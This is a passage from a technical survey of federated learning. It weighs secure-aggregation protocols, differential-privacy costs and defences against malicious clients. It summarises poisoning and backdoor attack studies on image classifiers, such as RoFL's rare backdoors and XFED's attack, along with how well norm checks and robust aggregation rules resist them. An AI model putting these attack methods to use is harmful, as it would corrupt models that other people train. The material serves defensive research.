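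ByITFL adapts FLTrust, so the server again needs a reference dataset. Clients split their updates into shares, check one another's shares and calculate the weighted sum on them. Nobody sees a distance or a client's weight. But the clients can only compute polynomials on shares, and a polynomial that is zero over a whole range is zero everywhere. ByITFL therefore has to approximate FLTrust's cut-off, which gives zero weight to updates that point away from the reference.

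A polynomial of higher degree can approximate it better but requires more honest clients. With $b$ malicious clients, $e$ dropouts, a polynomial of degree $\tau$ and updates cut into $m$ pieces, the number of clients must satisfy

$$n \ge 2b + (\tau + 2)(m + t - 1) + e + 1.$$

ByITFL can withstand 13 colluding clients with a polynomial of degree 3, but only nine with degree 5, assuming 100 clients, ten malicious clients, ten dropouts and uncut updates.

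The main drawback is heavy communication, since each client's traffic grows with $dn^3/m + n^4$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. In Egger and Bitar's design, traffic grows only with $dn^2$, but the server learns the distances and is assumed not to collude with any client. The design also requires $n$ to exceed both $3b$ and $2(z+b)$, where $z$ is the number of clients that collude with one another. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, $z$ can be at most 29.

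These growth rates leave out constant factors. Setting those to one, with four bytes per number and uncut updates, gives a rough idea of the traffic per client in each round:

| Design | What the server learns besides the aggregate | Private if the server colludes with some clients? | 10 clients, 1 million parameters | 100 clients, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Distances and a little more | Only partly, because of the distances | 40 MB | 4 GB |
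| Egger and Bitar | Distances | No guarantee | 400 MB | 440 GB |
| ByITFL | Nothing | Yes, up to $t$ clients | 4 GB | 44 TB |

ByITFL might suit ten hospitals with a small model, but 44 terabytes per client is far too much. Cutting each update into nine pieces would reduce this to about 5 terabytes, but ByITFL could then withstand only five colluding clients instead of 13. A variant called LoByITFL needs much less communication, but it relies on a trusted third party, though only once, before training starts.

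Egger and Bitar reduce traffic by replacing each gradient with an estimate that takes less data to send, which they tested on fine-tuning language models. For example, clients can report how steeply the error changes in a few random directions. If each client reported ten slopes, however, the distances would describe points in only ten dimensions, and the server could work out everyone else's slopes with the help of 11 colluding clients. Egger and Bitar's assumption that clients don't collude with the server would then matter even more.

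The server also learns the distances between the sums of nearest neighbours, but these give it no new information. Each sum combines the same number of updates, so the server can calculate these distances from the ones it already has.

*PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) falls between revealing distances and revealing only the aggregate. It defines "aggregated privacy", which lets the server learn sums of statistics over all clients but no individual client's statistics. It protects against a passive server that colludes with up to $T$ malicious clients. The clients prove to one another that they have followed the protocol, using a version of the proofs from Prio.

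This works for robust rules that need only sums. One of PriRoAgg's two versions uses the signs of the updates to defend against backdoors. For each parameter, the server learns how many more updates raise it than lower it, and it can reverse the change if too few updates agree on the direction. For the updates 4, 5 and 100, the signs add up to 3, so even this sum reveals that all three are positive. The other version uses a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Egger and Bitar consider that rule less robust than Multi-Krum.

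PriRoAgg also cuts updates into pieces, which shortens the shares. With ten pieces, 100 clients and ResNet-18, each client would upload about 450 megabytes of shares, plus the proofs, instead of more than 4 gigabytes with BREA. The commitments that keep the shares consistent stay the same size however large the model is. But with more pieces, PriRoAgg tolerates fewer colluding clients, because recovering ten pieces hidden from $T$ clients takes $T + 10$ shares.

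All of these designs publish the aggregate, so the server can still compare aggregates from different rounds. "Perfect" privacy in ByITFL means that the protocol reveals nothing beyond these aggregates. Only adding noise or publishing less informative aggregates can reduce what the server learns from them.

### Measuring the leaks

To find out how much the aggregate leaks in practice, researchers could repeat the tests by Kerkouche and colleagues with participation records from a real system and thousands of examples per client. They should report how many clients the server identifies correctly when it wrongly flags, say, one in 1,000, because an F1 score from a test in which 10% of clients have the target image is a poor guide to how well the server could find one patient's record among 100 hospitals. Running the test with and without the list of clients that the robust rule rejected would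 show how much the defence adds to the leak.

Researchers could measure how much distances help an attacker by giving the same attacker the totals alone, then the totals and distances, with zero, two, ten and 33 colluding clients. The test should include a small regression and a model with millions of parameters, and the colluding clients should choose their updates to suit the attack. If two colluding clients sharply raise the success rate on the large model, designers should stop treating distances as harmless. If they don't, the lower-overhead protocols would be easier to justify.

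To help find flaws such as PEFL's, designers could publish every message each server receives in a small run, along with the true updates, and invite others to recover the updates from the messages. They should also state in their proofs exactly which values each server learns, including when it colludes with one client.

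## What differential privacy costs when the server is curious

Cryptography can ensure that a passive server sees only the aggregate, but it can't limit what the aggregate reveals or stop a client from submitting harmful values. Bangalore, Cheu and Venkitasubramaniam make both points in *PRIME*, which describes a protocol for computing private averages. Differential privacy limits what the aggregate reveals, but when clients add the noise themselves instead of trusting the server to do it, the model becomes less accurate and attackers become harder to detect.

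### How noise hides attackers

Suppose a model has a million parameters, each honest update has length 1, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter. The noise vector then has a length of about √1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100.

An attacker skips the noise and sends a harmful update of length 50. A norm check has to accept honest updates of length 100, so it accepts this one too. Krum does worse. With noise, any two honest updates are about 141 apart, but the attacker's update is only about 112 from each of them, so it gets a better score than any honest update. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that noise added by clients increases the variance of honest updates, which weakens robust aggregation.

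### A lower bound for passive servers

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy any algorithm must lose if it resists malicious clients and gives honest clients differential privacy against a passive server. Up to constants and logarithms, the error is at least

$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{fG^2}{n}.$$

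Here $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ the maximum number of malicious ones (fewer than half), $m$ the number of records each client holds, and $d$ the number of model parameters. The error is the expected gap, on the honest clients' data, between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss. $G^2$ limits how much honest clients differ, measured by the average squared distance between their gradients and the mean honest gradient. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ privacy guarantee covers everything a client sends during training, but it protects individual records rather than a client's whole dataset.

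The three parts of the formula are the costs of privacy, of the interaction between privacy and robustness, and of robustness.

Changing one record changes a client's average by about $1/m$, so to protect the record the client must add noise with a standard deviation of about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ to each parameter. Averaging over $n$ clients divides the variance by $n$, so the total variance across $d$ parameters is about $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$. To prove that no method does better, Allouah and colleagues imagine giving all $n$ clients the same dataset. The algorithm then uses each record $n$ times, which weakens its privacy from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Substituting $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for $\varepsilon$ in a known lower bound for a single dataset, $d/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$, gives the same result.

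A one-parameter model shows how privacy and robustness interact. One client has private data, $f$ clients hold only the value −1, and the rest hold only +1. Any $f$ clients could be malicious, so the server's output must be close to the average of every group of $n-f$ clients. Allouah and colleagues show that such an output also gives an estimate of the private client's average, with a squared error at most about $n/f$ times the output's own. Privacy prevents anyone from estimating that average with a squared error much below $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$, so the output's squared error must be at least about $f/(n\varepsilon^2m^2)$.

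Robustness reduces accuracy even without privacy. Suppose the updates are again 4, 5 and 100, and one client may be lying. The average of the honest updates could be 4.5, 52 or 52.5, depending on which client is lying. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 28.5, which could still be off by 24.

The proof requires epsilon to be at most $1/(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)})$, which is about 0.0067 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each. It also requires $2^{-m^{1-\gamma}} \le n\delta \le 1/(8m^{1+\gamma})$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which keeps $\delta$ below about one in 800,000 in this example. According to Allouah and colleagues, a different proof would remove these conditions but give a slightly weaker bound. The theorem also covers only algorithms whose error is at most $(f+1)/(100(n-f))$. When the formula gives a much larger value, the theorem therefore proves only that no algorithm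 can get below this threshold.

### A million parameters and ten attackers

Suppose 100 clients, ten of them malicious, train a model with a million parameters. The privacy term is $10{,}000/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ and the interaction term is $0.1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$, which is 100,000 times smaller. This ratio is always $d/f$, regardless of epsilon and the number of records. For large models, then, the harm from privacy comes mainly from the noise itself rather than from the help it gives attackers. The interaction matters more for tiny models. In a regression with 11 parameters and 30 attackers, the interaction term would be almost three times the privacy term.

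With 1,000 records per client and an epsilon of 1, the privacy error term is 0.01 and the interaction term is 0.0000001. This epsilon is too large for the lower bound to apply, but the matching algorithm below allows it and has an error of the same form. The robustness term is $0.1G^2$, which is larger than the privacy term when $G^2$ is above 0.1. Clients with very different data may therefore lose more accuracy to the threat of poisoning than to privacy.

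A trusted server would reduce the error from privacy noise much further, because it could average all $nm$ records before adding noise. One record would then change the average by only about $1/(nm)$, and the error would be $d/(\varepsilon^2n^2m^2)$, which is $n$ times smaller. In the example it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and with a million phones it would be a million times smaller.

In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues conjectured that combining differential privacy with robustness to malicious clients was impractical, because the number of examples in each training step would have to grow with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on an unnecessarily strict definition of robustness. A model with 100 times as many parameters still needs ten times as many records per client to keep the error added by differential privacy constant, but this would be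 true even if no client were malicious.

### Looking for the direction with the most spread

The extra error from combining privacy with a poisoning defence stays this low only with a suitable aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues introduced one called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of $n-f$ updates, it measures the variance in the direction where that group varies most, then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. If the updates are 4, 5 and 100 and there is one attacker, the variance is 0.25 for 4 and 5, 2,304 for 4 and 100, and 2,256.25 for 5 and 100, so SMEA returns 4.5.

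This works well with privacy noise because the noise points in all directions, while attackers have to push in the same direction to move the average. In the example at the start of this section, each client's noise had length 100, and averaging 100 clients leaves noise of length 10. With so few clients, the individual clients' noise has a standard deviation of about 10 in the direction where it varies most. Ten attackers who all send the same update of length $L$ create a standard deviation of about $0.3L$, so they start to stand out when $L$ exceeds about 33. At that length they move the average by only 3.3, which is less than the noise left in it. The guarantee for the trimmed mean depends on the total noise across all directions, and would allow a shift about ten times as large.

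In the full algorithm, Safe-DSHB, clients limit the length of each record's gradient, add noise, and send a running average of their noisy gradients. The server uses SMEA to combine these averages. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards from a single minimum, the error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex.

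SMEA is also far too slow when there are many updates. With 100 updates, it has to check every possible group of 90, and there are about 17 trillion of them.

### Privacy and robustness with a trusted server

With a trusted server, privacy and robustness can support each other, as Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022. A robust estimate changes little when a few inputs change, so making it private takes little noise. Privacy also limits attackers, because a private estimate can't depend much on any one client. If epsilon is 0.1 per client, ten malicious clients can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{10 \times 0.1}$, or about 2.7, ignoring $\delta$. The argument fails when clients add their own noise, because malicious clients can leave it out.

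Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study a trusted server that protects all of a client's data, not just one record. Their lower bound for this case includes a privacy cost of about

$$\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the gradients. The number of records doesn't appear because, in the worst case, all of a client's records are the same. The factor $1+f/n$ is always below 1.5. With clients whose data differ, robustness therefore doesn't make privacy cheaper, but the interaction between them adds little.

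Their algorithm uses the trimmed mean, which suits a trusted server because the noise comes after the aggregation. The amount of noise needed then depends on how far one honest client can move the result. Suppose 501 clients send 1 and 500 send 0. If one client changes its 1 to a 0, the median drops from 1 to 0, so hiding that client would take a lot of noise. A trimmed mean that discards 250 values at each end changes by only 1/501.

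The server also mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy aggregate, which is already public. In the tests, the client's message made up 15% of the mixture, so the server could reduce the noise in the same proportion. This mixing can also help against attackers when there is no privacy noise. On MNIST, it raised the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 67.5% to 87.1% when malicious clients sent the reverse of the average honest update.

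### CafCor: noise that cancels in the sum

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, an algorithm designed to get close to this accuracy without a trusted server. Every pair of clients shares a random seed that the server doesn't know, and uses it to generate noise that one client adds and the other subtracts. Each client can also add independent noise, which doesn't cancel.

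Suppose clients 1 and 2 share the noise 2, clients 1 and 3 share −1, and clients 2 and 3 share 3. Leaving out the independent noise, they send:

- Client 1: 4 + 2 − 1 = 5
- Client 2: 5 − 2 + 3 = 6
- Client 3: 100 + 1 − 3 = 98

The total is still 109. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way, but they hide the individual values completely. CafCor's noise is limited, so the server can still see that client 3's update is unusual.

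In practice, each update carries about as much noise as it would under local differential privacy, so the server needs a rule that can find attackers despite the noise. CafCor uses CAF, a faster rule related to SMEA. CAF starts by giving every update a weight of 1. It then finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of updates that lie far from the mean in that direction. It repeats these two steps until the total weight falls below $n-2f$, then returns the weighted average from the iteration with the least spread.

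For the values 4, 5 and 100 with one attacker, the first step changes the weights to 0.74, 0.76 and 0, and the final result is about 4.5. In a timing test with 30 clients and 10 million parameters, CAF took 100 times as long as plain averaging, while SMEA took more than 117,000 times as long.

The privacy guarantee is called secret-based local differential privacy. It covers everything the server sees, including any seeds that colluding clients reveal. If every client reveals its seeds, the server can remove all the shared noise, and only the independent noise still protects anyone. Under the usual assumptions, with the clipping bound set to 1 and logarithms left out, the error is at most about

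$$\frac{(f+1)d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{f}{n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{f}{n}G^2.$$

The privacy guarantee again covers all of a client's data, and $G$ now measures how much clients differ in any single direction. The factor $f+1$ appears because noise shared with malicious clients may not cancel. With no malicious clients, the error matches that of a trusted server. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the main part of the error is 11 times its size with a trusted server, compared with 100 times for local differential privacy. The bound depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With the trimmed mean, it would be about 90 times worse than with CAF, and ten times worse than the usual rate for local differential privacy.

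### How well CafCor works in tests

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan tested CafCor with 100 clients over 30 rounds of training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The honest clients had similar data. The malicious clients used an attack called "A Little Is Enough", which shifts updates so slightly that they blend in with the honest ones.

With five malicious clients and no collusion, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, matching ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. When all five malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, accuracy fell to 75% on MNIST but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. Collusion can lower accuracy because clients have to add more noise to keep the same epsilon.

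Ten malicious clients reduced accuracy slightly when they didn't collude and more when they did, particularly on MNIST. CafCor was still much more accurate than ordinary training with local differential privacy, which struggled to exceed 30% even without attackers. The tests covered only cases where none or all of the malicious clients colluded, so they don't show how accuracy changes when only some do.

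These accuracies come with very weak formal privacy. Epsilon was 27.8 on MNIST with five malicious clients, 26.4 with ten, and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At 26.4, one client's data can raise the probability of an output by a factor of about 290 billion. The theorem requires epsilon below $\log(1/\delta)$, which was 9.2 in these tests, so the researchers calculated the privacy level numerically instead.

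By a standard conversion, reducing epsilon from 26.4 to 1 would require about 330 times the noise variance. According to CafCor's bound, offsetting the added noise would take about 1,800 clients if ten were malicious, or about 30,000 if 10% were malicious.

The result without collusion depends on another questionable assumption. The theorem allows clients to leave out the independent noise if at least one malicious client keeps its seeds secret, because the noise it shares with honest clients protects them. But if that client follows the protocol, its message contains the matching noise, so all the noise cancels and the server learns the exact sum. The tests with collusion are therefore a better guide to what CafCor can safely offer.

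The "untrusted" server in the paper's title is also passive and runs CAF as instructed. A malicious server could skip the filter or change the model. Changing the model shouldn't break the privacy guarantee, because clients limit their own updates and add noise to them. Fake clients could break it, as they can when clients share the noise under secure aggregation. The server would then know every seed the target uses, and only the target's small independent noise would remain.

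### Adding noise inside a secure computation

Clients can instead add small amounts of noise and use cryptography to hide everything except the noisy total. In *PRIME*, clients split their updates among several servers and prove that the updates pass a norm check. Fewer than a third of the servers may be malicious, so at least four servers are needed to withstand one malicious server. Unlike CafCor, *PRIME* protects both privacy and the correctness of the result against a malicious server.

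*Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation with Malicious Security*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, shows that epsilon rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/(n-t)}$ if $t$ of $n$ clients are malicious and leave out their share of the noise. With ten malicious clients out of 100, epsilon rises by only about 5%.

The norm check is a bigger problem because it has to allow for the noise. Suppose 100 clients have updates of length at most 1, the model has a million parameters, and epsilon is 1. Each client's noise again has a length of about 100, so the servers must accept updates that long. Ten attackers can send updates of length 100 in the same direction and shift the average by 10, as much as the noise does.

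With 10,000 clients, 1,000 of them malicious, the attackers can shift the average by 1, but the noise has a length of only 0.1. In large systems, attackers therefore distort the average more than the noise does. Bangalore and colleagues prove that no similar scheme that applies only a simple linear correction to the total can avoid this, unless its estimates are biased even without attackers.

The table compares the approaches for a million parameters, an epsilon of 1, and 10% malicious clients. It gives approximate squared errors from the published bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the robustness term $fG^2/n$. Every approach protects a client's whole dataset, and updates have length at most 1.

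| Who adds the noise | 100 clients | 10,000 clients | 1 million clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client independently | 10,000 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Pairs of clients (CafCor) | 1,100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Clients, inside a secure computation (PRIME) | 200 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A trusted server, with the trimmed mean | 110 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

An error above 1 means that the noise or the attackers can overwhelm the updates. For 100 hospitals, even a trusted server can't guarantee a useful result at this level of privacy. Protecting individual records would work better, because the error then falls as each hospital contributes more records. A TEE could add noise as a trusted server does, but only if its hardware protection holds.

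Giskard has no server. Small committees of clients use secure computation to find a noisy median by counting. Suppose the values are 4, 5 and 100, and the allowed range is 0 to 128. The committees count how many values are at most 64. Two of the three are, so the median is at most 64. Repeating this with 32, 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 narrows the answer to 5. An attacker can change each count by only one, and the committees add noise to every count before revealing it. Touat and colleagues tested the protocol with up to a million participants. It tolerates just under a quarter of participants being malicious, and the busiest participant sends nearly 1,000 times less data than in the closest competing system.

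However, each parameter needs its own search, and one client affects all the counts. Spreading an epsilon of about 8 over a million parameters, with ten counts each, would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2,200 to each count. That much noise would obscure a count of 1,000 clients but not a count of a million.

### Newer theory, but still small models

The 2023 lower bound applies to how well a model fits its training data, but users care about how well it works on new data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between the two, again with a passive server and noise added by each client. Adding noise can widen the gap when privacy is weak, because it makes attackers more effective, but narrows it when privacy is strong. The turning point depends on whether attackers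 can tell that a particular record was used in training, since they need this information to do the most harm.

Strong privacy can still make a model less accurate, even if the gap between its performance on old and new data is small. A model that has learned almost nothing also has a small gap, because it does equally badly on both.

Most earlier proofs assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm, which combines clipping with running averages on both the clients and the server, works without this assumption. But they tested it only on MNIST.

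The trimmed mean with a trusted server did better than CafCor, as the theory predicts. Xiang and colleagues tested with more clients, 250 of 1,000 being malicious, but also used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The layer sizes they list add up to about 26,000 parameters, compared with 431,080 in the CafCor tests and 11 million in ResNet-18.

In the worst case, moving from CafCor's test network to ResNet-18 would multiply the main loss of utility from differential privacy by 26. The loss could be smaller if the useful part of the gradients lies in a few directions, but finding out would require tests on larger models.

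## Whether the affordable checks stop poisoning

Relying on servers to be passive so that Krum, FLTrust or a clustering rule can run on hidden updates makes sense only if those rules stop attacks that a norm check lets through.

### How far a bounded attacker can push

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and each honest update has length 1. Without a check, one attacker can send an update of length 100 and move the average by 1. With a bound of 1.5 on update length, the same attacker can move it by at most 0.015. In general, attackers who make up a share $\alpha$ of the clients can move the average by at most $\alpha B$, where $B$ is the bound.

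The damage depends on how closely the honest clients' updates agree. Suppose only a tenth of each update's length lies in a shared direction and the rest averages out. Ninety honest clients then move the model by 0.09 in that direction, while ten attackers can push it back by 0.15. In this example, attackers can reverse the training once they make up more than about 6% of clients.

A norm check stops a single attacker from boosting its update, but it allows small, persistent updates with a well-chosen target. If the attacker pushes the model in a direction that hardly affects results on the honest clients' data, their updates don't undo the change, and a shift of 0.015 per round adds up to 1.5 after 100 rounds.

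### Common and rare backdoors

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of attack. They trained a digit classifier with 3,383 clients, 30 of them in each round, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients, 40 in each round. Some backdoors targeted common inputs, for example by making the model read a 7 as a 1. Others targeted rare inputs, such as European-style 7s, or Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker wanted the model to classify as trucks.

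Without a check, one attacker could plant a common backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for CIFAR-10. Bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped this, even when the attacker optimised its update for the bound. Bounds of 1.0 and 5.0 also prevented common backdoors when one attacker took part in every round, and they hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

On the digits task, limiting the length of each client's update to 0.1 slowed honest training, while a limit of 10 let the attacks through. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 1.5 times the median update length, which shrinks as training converges. Clients can report their own lengths without proof, because the median stays reliable as long as most clients report honestly.

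With this bound, the results depended on the number of attackers and the target:

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Common backdoor, few attackers | Close to 0% success with up to 6.6% attackers | Low success with up to 5% |
| Common backdoor, many attackers | Over 50% success with 26.7% attackers | Over 50% success with 50% |
| Rare backdoor, one attacker in every round | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

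Rare backdoors survive because honest clients have few examples that would correct the mistake. The model has to memorise unusual examples to do well on them, and it memorises the attacker's in the same way. In the tests, it took fewer than 100 rounds to learn to classify images of random noise as the attacker wanted. Attackers can also make a common input rare by adding a small pattern of pixels, but they must then be able to add that pattern to the images they want the finished model to misclassify.

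Attackers who only mislabelled their data and then trained normally were about as successful with rare backdoors as those who wrote their updates directly. Proving that a client computed its update correctly, as a TEE can, would therefore not stop these attacks.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in AlphaFL and add that a strong attacker can avoid detection by occasionally weakening its attack. AlphaFL's tags can guarantee that the servers apply the norm check correctly, but not that the check stops the attack.

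The attacker does have to take part repeatedly, because under the bound even rare backdoors failed when the attacker joined only one round. One attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3% of participants in the digit test and 2.5% in the CIFAR-10 test. If only 0.01% of clients were malicious, a round of 30 would include one about once every 333 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that an attacker must control more than 1% of all clients to take part consistently. Fake clients might be an easier way to reach that share. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Deshmukh, 2024) proposes two attacks on RoFL that use them, but doesn't test either.

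### Fewer than 1% malicious clients

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that attackers rarely control even 1% of a large system. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who write updates directly. Many earlier studies assumed 20% or more. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and bypass their security, or build a botnet and keep it hidden.

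The cost of reaching these percentages depends heavily on the size of the system. Google had 35.5 million phones available for Gboard's Japanese model, so 1% would be 355,000 phones and cost about $8.9 million. In a system with 100,000 phones, 1% would cost $25,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers needed to run the attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that try to make the model fail in general. With plain averaging, the accuracy was:

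| Dataset and number of clients | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% write harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters (34,000) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase, shopping records (5,000) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because another part of the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for harmful updates.

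They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but they report the best accuracy that the model reaches in any round, which makes averaging look more robust than it is. They acknowledge that without a check, a single enormous update stops all further learning. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, a malicious client should take part about 2.5 times in 500 rounds. The last column may therefore mostly show how far training got before the first attack. An operator could go back to the best saved model, but the next attack would ruin it again.

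The results with a norm check are much more convincing. When up to 1% of clients were malicious, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, whether the server used a norm check, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The norm check shortened long updates instead of rejecting them, but an attacker who knows the bound has the same influence either way.

In a longer test, however, the norm check lost up to 5 points of accuracy after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. This benefit is small and hardly justifies giving up protection against a malicious server.

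The study didn't test backdoors, and attackers made up at least 2.5% of each round in Lycklama and colleagues' tests. It is therefore unclear how well rare backdoors work under a norm check when fewer than 1% of clients are malicious and the server selects clients at random. The arithmetic suggests they would work poorly, but a backdoor that honest clients rarely correct might build up over thousands of rounds.

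None of this applies directly to small groups of organisations, because one malicious hospital out of ten is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect on a system of 50 organisations, but the attackers were a small share of the organisations' users, and they didn't test organisations that send harmful updates. They argue that such attacks are unlikely because banks and hospitals are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. This is reasonable, but it relies on contracts and incentives, as does the case for assuming a passive server.

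### From 5% to 30%

When 10% of clients are compromised, a norm check no longer reliably protects the model, but a more complex rule may not help. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than the norm check on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

Newer attacks are harder for the complex rules to stop. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one in which the malicious clients never communicate with each other. Each trains honestly, then moves its result back towards zero by an amount it estimates from past changes in the shared model. Suppose the model has one parameter, which moved by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 in the last five rounds. The median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1. The attack adds four times that distance to the median, so the client moves its result back by 7. The client doesn't need to know the server's rule or see anyone else's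 update.

Mouri and colleagues compared this attack with seven others, using 20% malicious clients. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the rule in use, so the table shows the largest drop in accuracy for each rule, in percentage points. Without an attack, accuracy was 80–87% on CIFAR-10 and 71–76% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | EMNIST, 50,000 clients |
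|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| Median | 38.2 | 15.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.4 | 23.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| FLAME | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| FLTrust | 9.4 | 6.9 |

FLAME did little better than plain averaging, but it held up well in the tests of ABBR, the compressed two-server scheme, against the same share of attackers who knew the rule. A rule that withstands one set of adaptive attacks can therefore fail against another.

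Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is good enough in practice. They argue that malware could infect many phones and attack from each one independently, without the traffic that might expose a botnet. Such an attack would be easier to hide once the phones were infected, but the argument doesn't show that anyone could infect 20% of them. More worryingly, attackers who controlled only 5% of clients broke five of the tested rules on MNIST, including FLAME. This result changes the assessment above of attacks at 5%, but it is little evidence about systems in which attackers control 0.1% of clients.

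*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules with 20 clients, 10% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, plain averaging reached 37% accuracy, the median 32%, FLTrust 56% and Krum 73%. Two rules that cluster updates, FLGuardian and the paper's own EnCAgg, reached 80% and 81%, but a third, DPFLA, reached only 40%. The choice of rule therefore matters more than whether the server compares clients at all.

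FLTrust's results also differ between the two studies. It lost 24 points in this test, but at most 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 in Mouri and colleagues' tests, which had twice the share of attackers. The studies used different models and versions of the attacks, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. In Mouri and colleagues' tests on the Purchase dataset, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's reference data became less representative.

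Neither study tested a plain norm check, although designers need this comparison most. The "A Little Is Enough" attack uses updates that look ordinary, so a norm check would probably accept them and do little better than plain averaging. The check might do better against XFED, whose updates could have larger norms than honest ones.

*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the necessary comparison. Its benchmark, FLPoison, tests 17 defences, including a norm check, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, against 15 attacks. The attacks that most reduced overall accuracy differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a test with one attack and one dataset is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

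When attackers control around 10% of the clients, a better aggregation rule can help a lot, and Multi-Krum or a rule with a trusted reference looks like the best choice. But a better rule helps only if the attackers don't also control the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone who controls more than 10% of an app's clients, such as an insider at the company that makes it, can probably control the server too. The extra protection is therefore most useful to small groups of organisations, where one malicious member can make up 10% of the clients without access to the server.

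### Above 30%

Rules that follow the majority can't work once most clients are malicious. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested rules on CIFAR-10 with 60% malicious clients, and every rule except FLTrust and EnCAgg fell below 20% accuracy. FLTrust reached 79% against one attack but about 20% against the other two. EnCAgg stayed above 80% against all three.

EnCAgg can do this because the server knows that at least two particular clients are honest. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and compares the clients only along those. It keeps the cluster near the known honest clients, then makes a second pass to recover honest updates slightly outside it.

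An attacker who knows the rule can stay close to the honest clients in those two directions and push in a third, but the push can't be too large. If 10% of clients share a hidden push of length $L$, they create a standard deviation of at least $0.3L$ in its direction. Once this exceeds the spread in the second of the two chosen directions, the server checks the attackers' direction instead of that one. If that spread is 1, $L$ can be at most about 3.3, which moves the average by 0.33. If 60% of clients are malicious, they can move it by about 1.2.

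Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, apparently on MNIST. EnCAgg reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients, which means little because plain averaging reached 95.5% under the same attack. Its 94.7% accuracy with 60% malicious clients is more impressive, since no other rule did better than 76%. But the test didn't include backdoors, and the server saw every update. A private version would have to find the two directions and cluster the clients without exposing their updates.

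When attackers make up more than about 30% of clients, a norm check can't protect the model, since even common backdoors get past it. A defence then needs a trusted reference that the attackers can't outvote, such as clean data or clients known to be honest.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A hospital that treats rare diseases may send an update that differs greatly from those of other hospitals. A norm check accepts the update if its norm is within the limit, but a rule that compares clients' updates may reject it as an attack.

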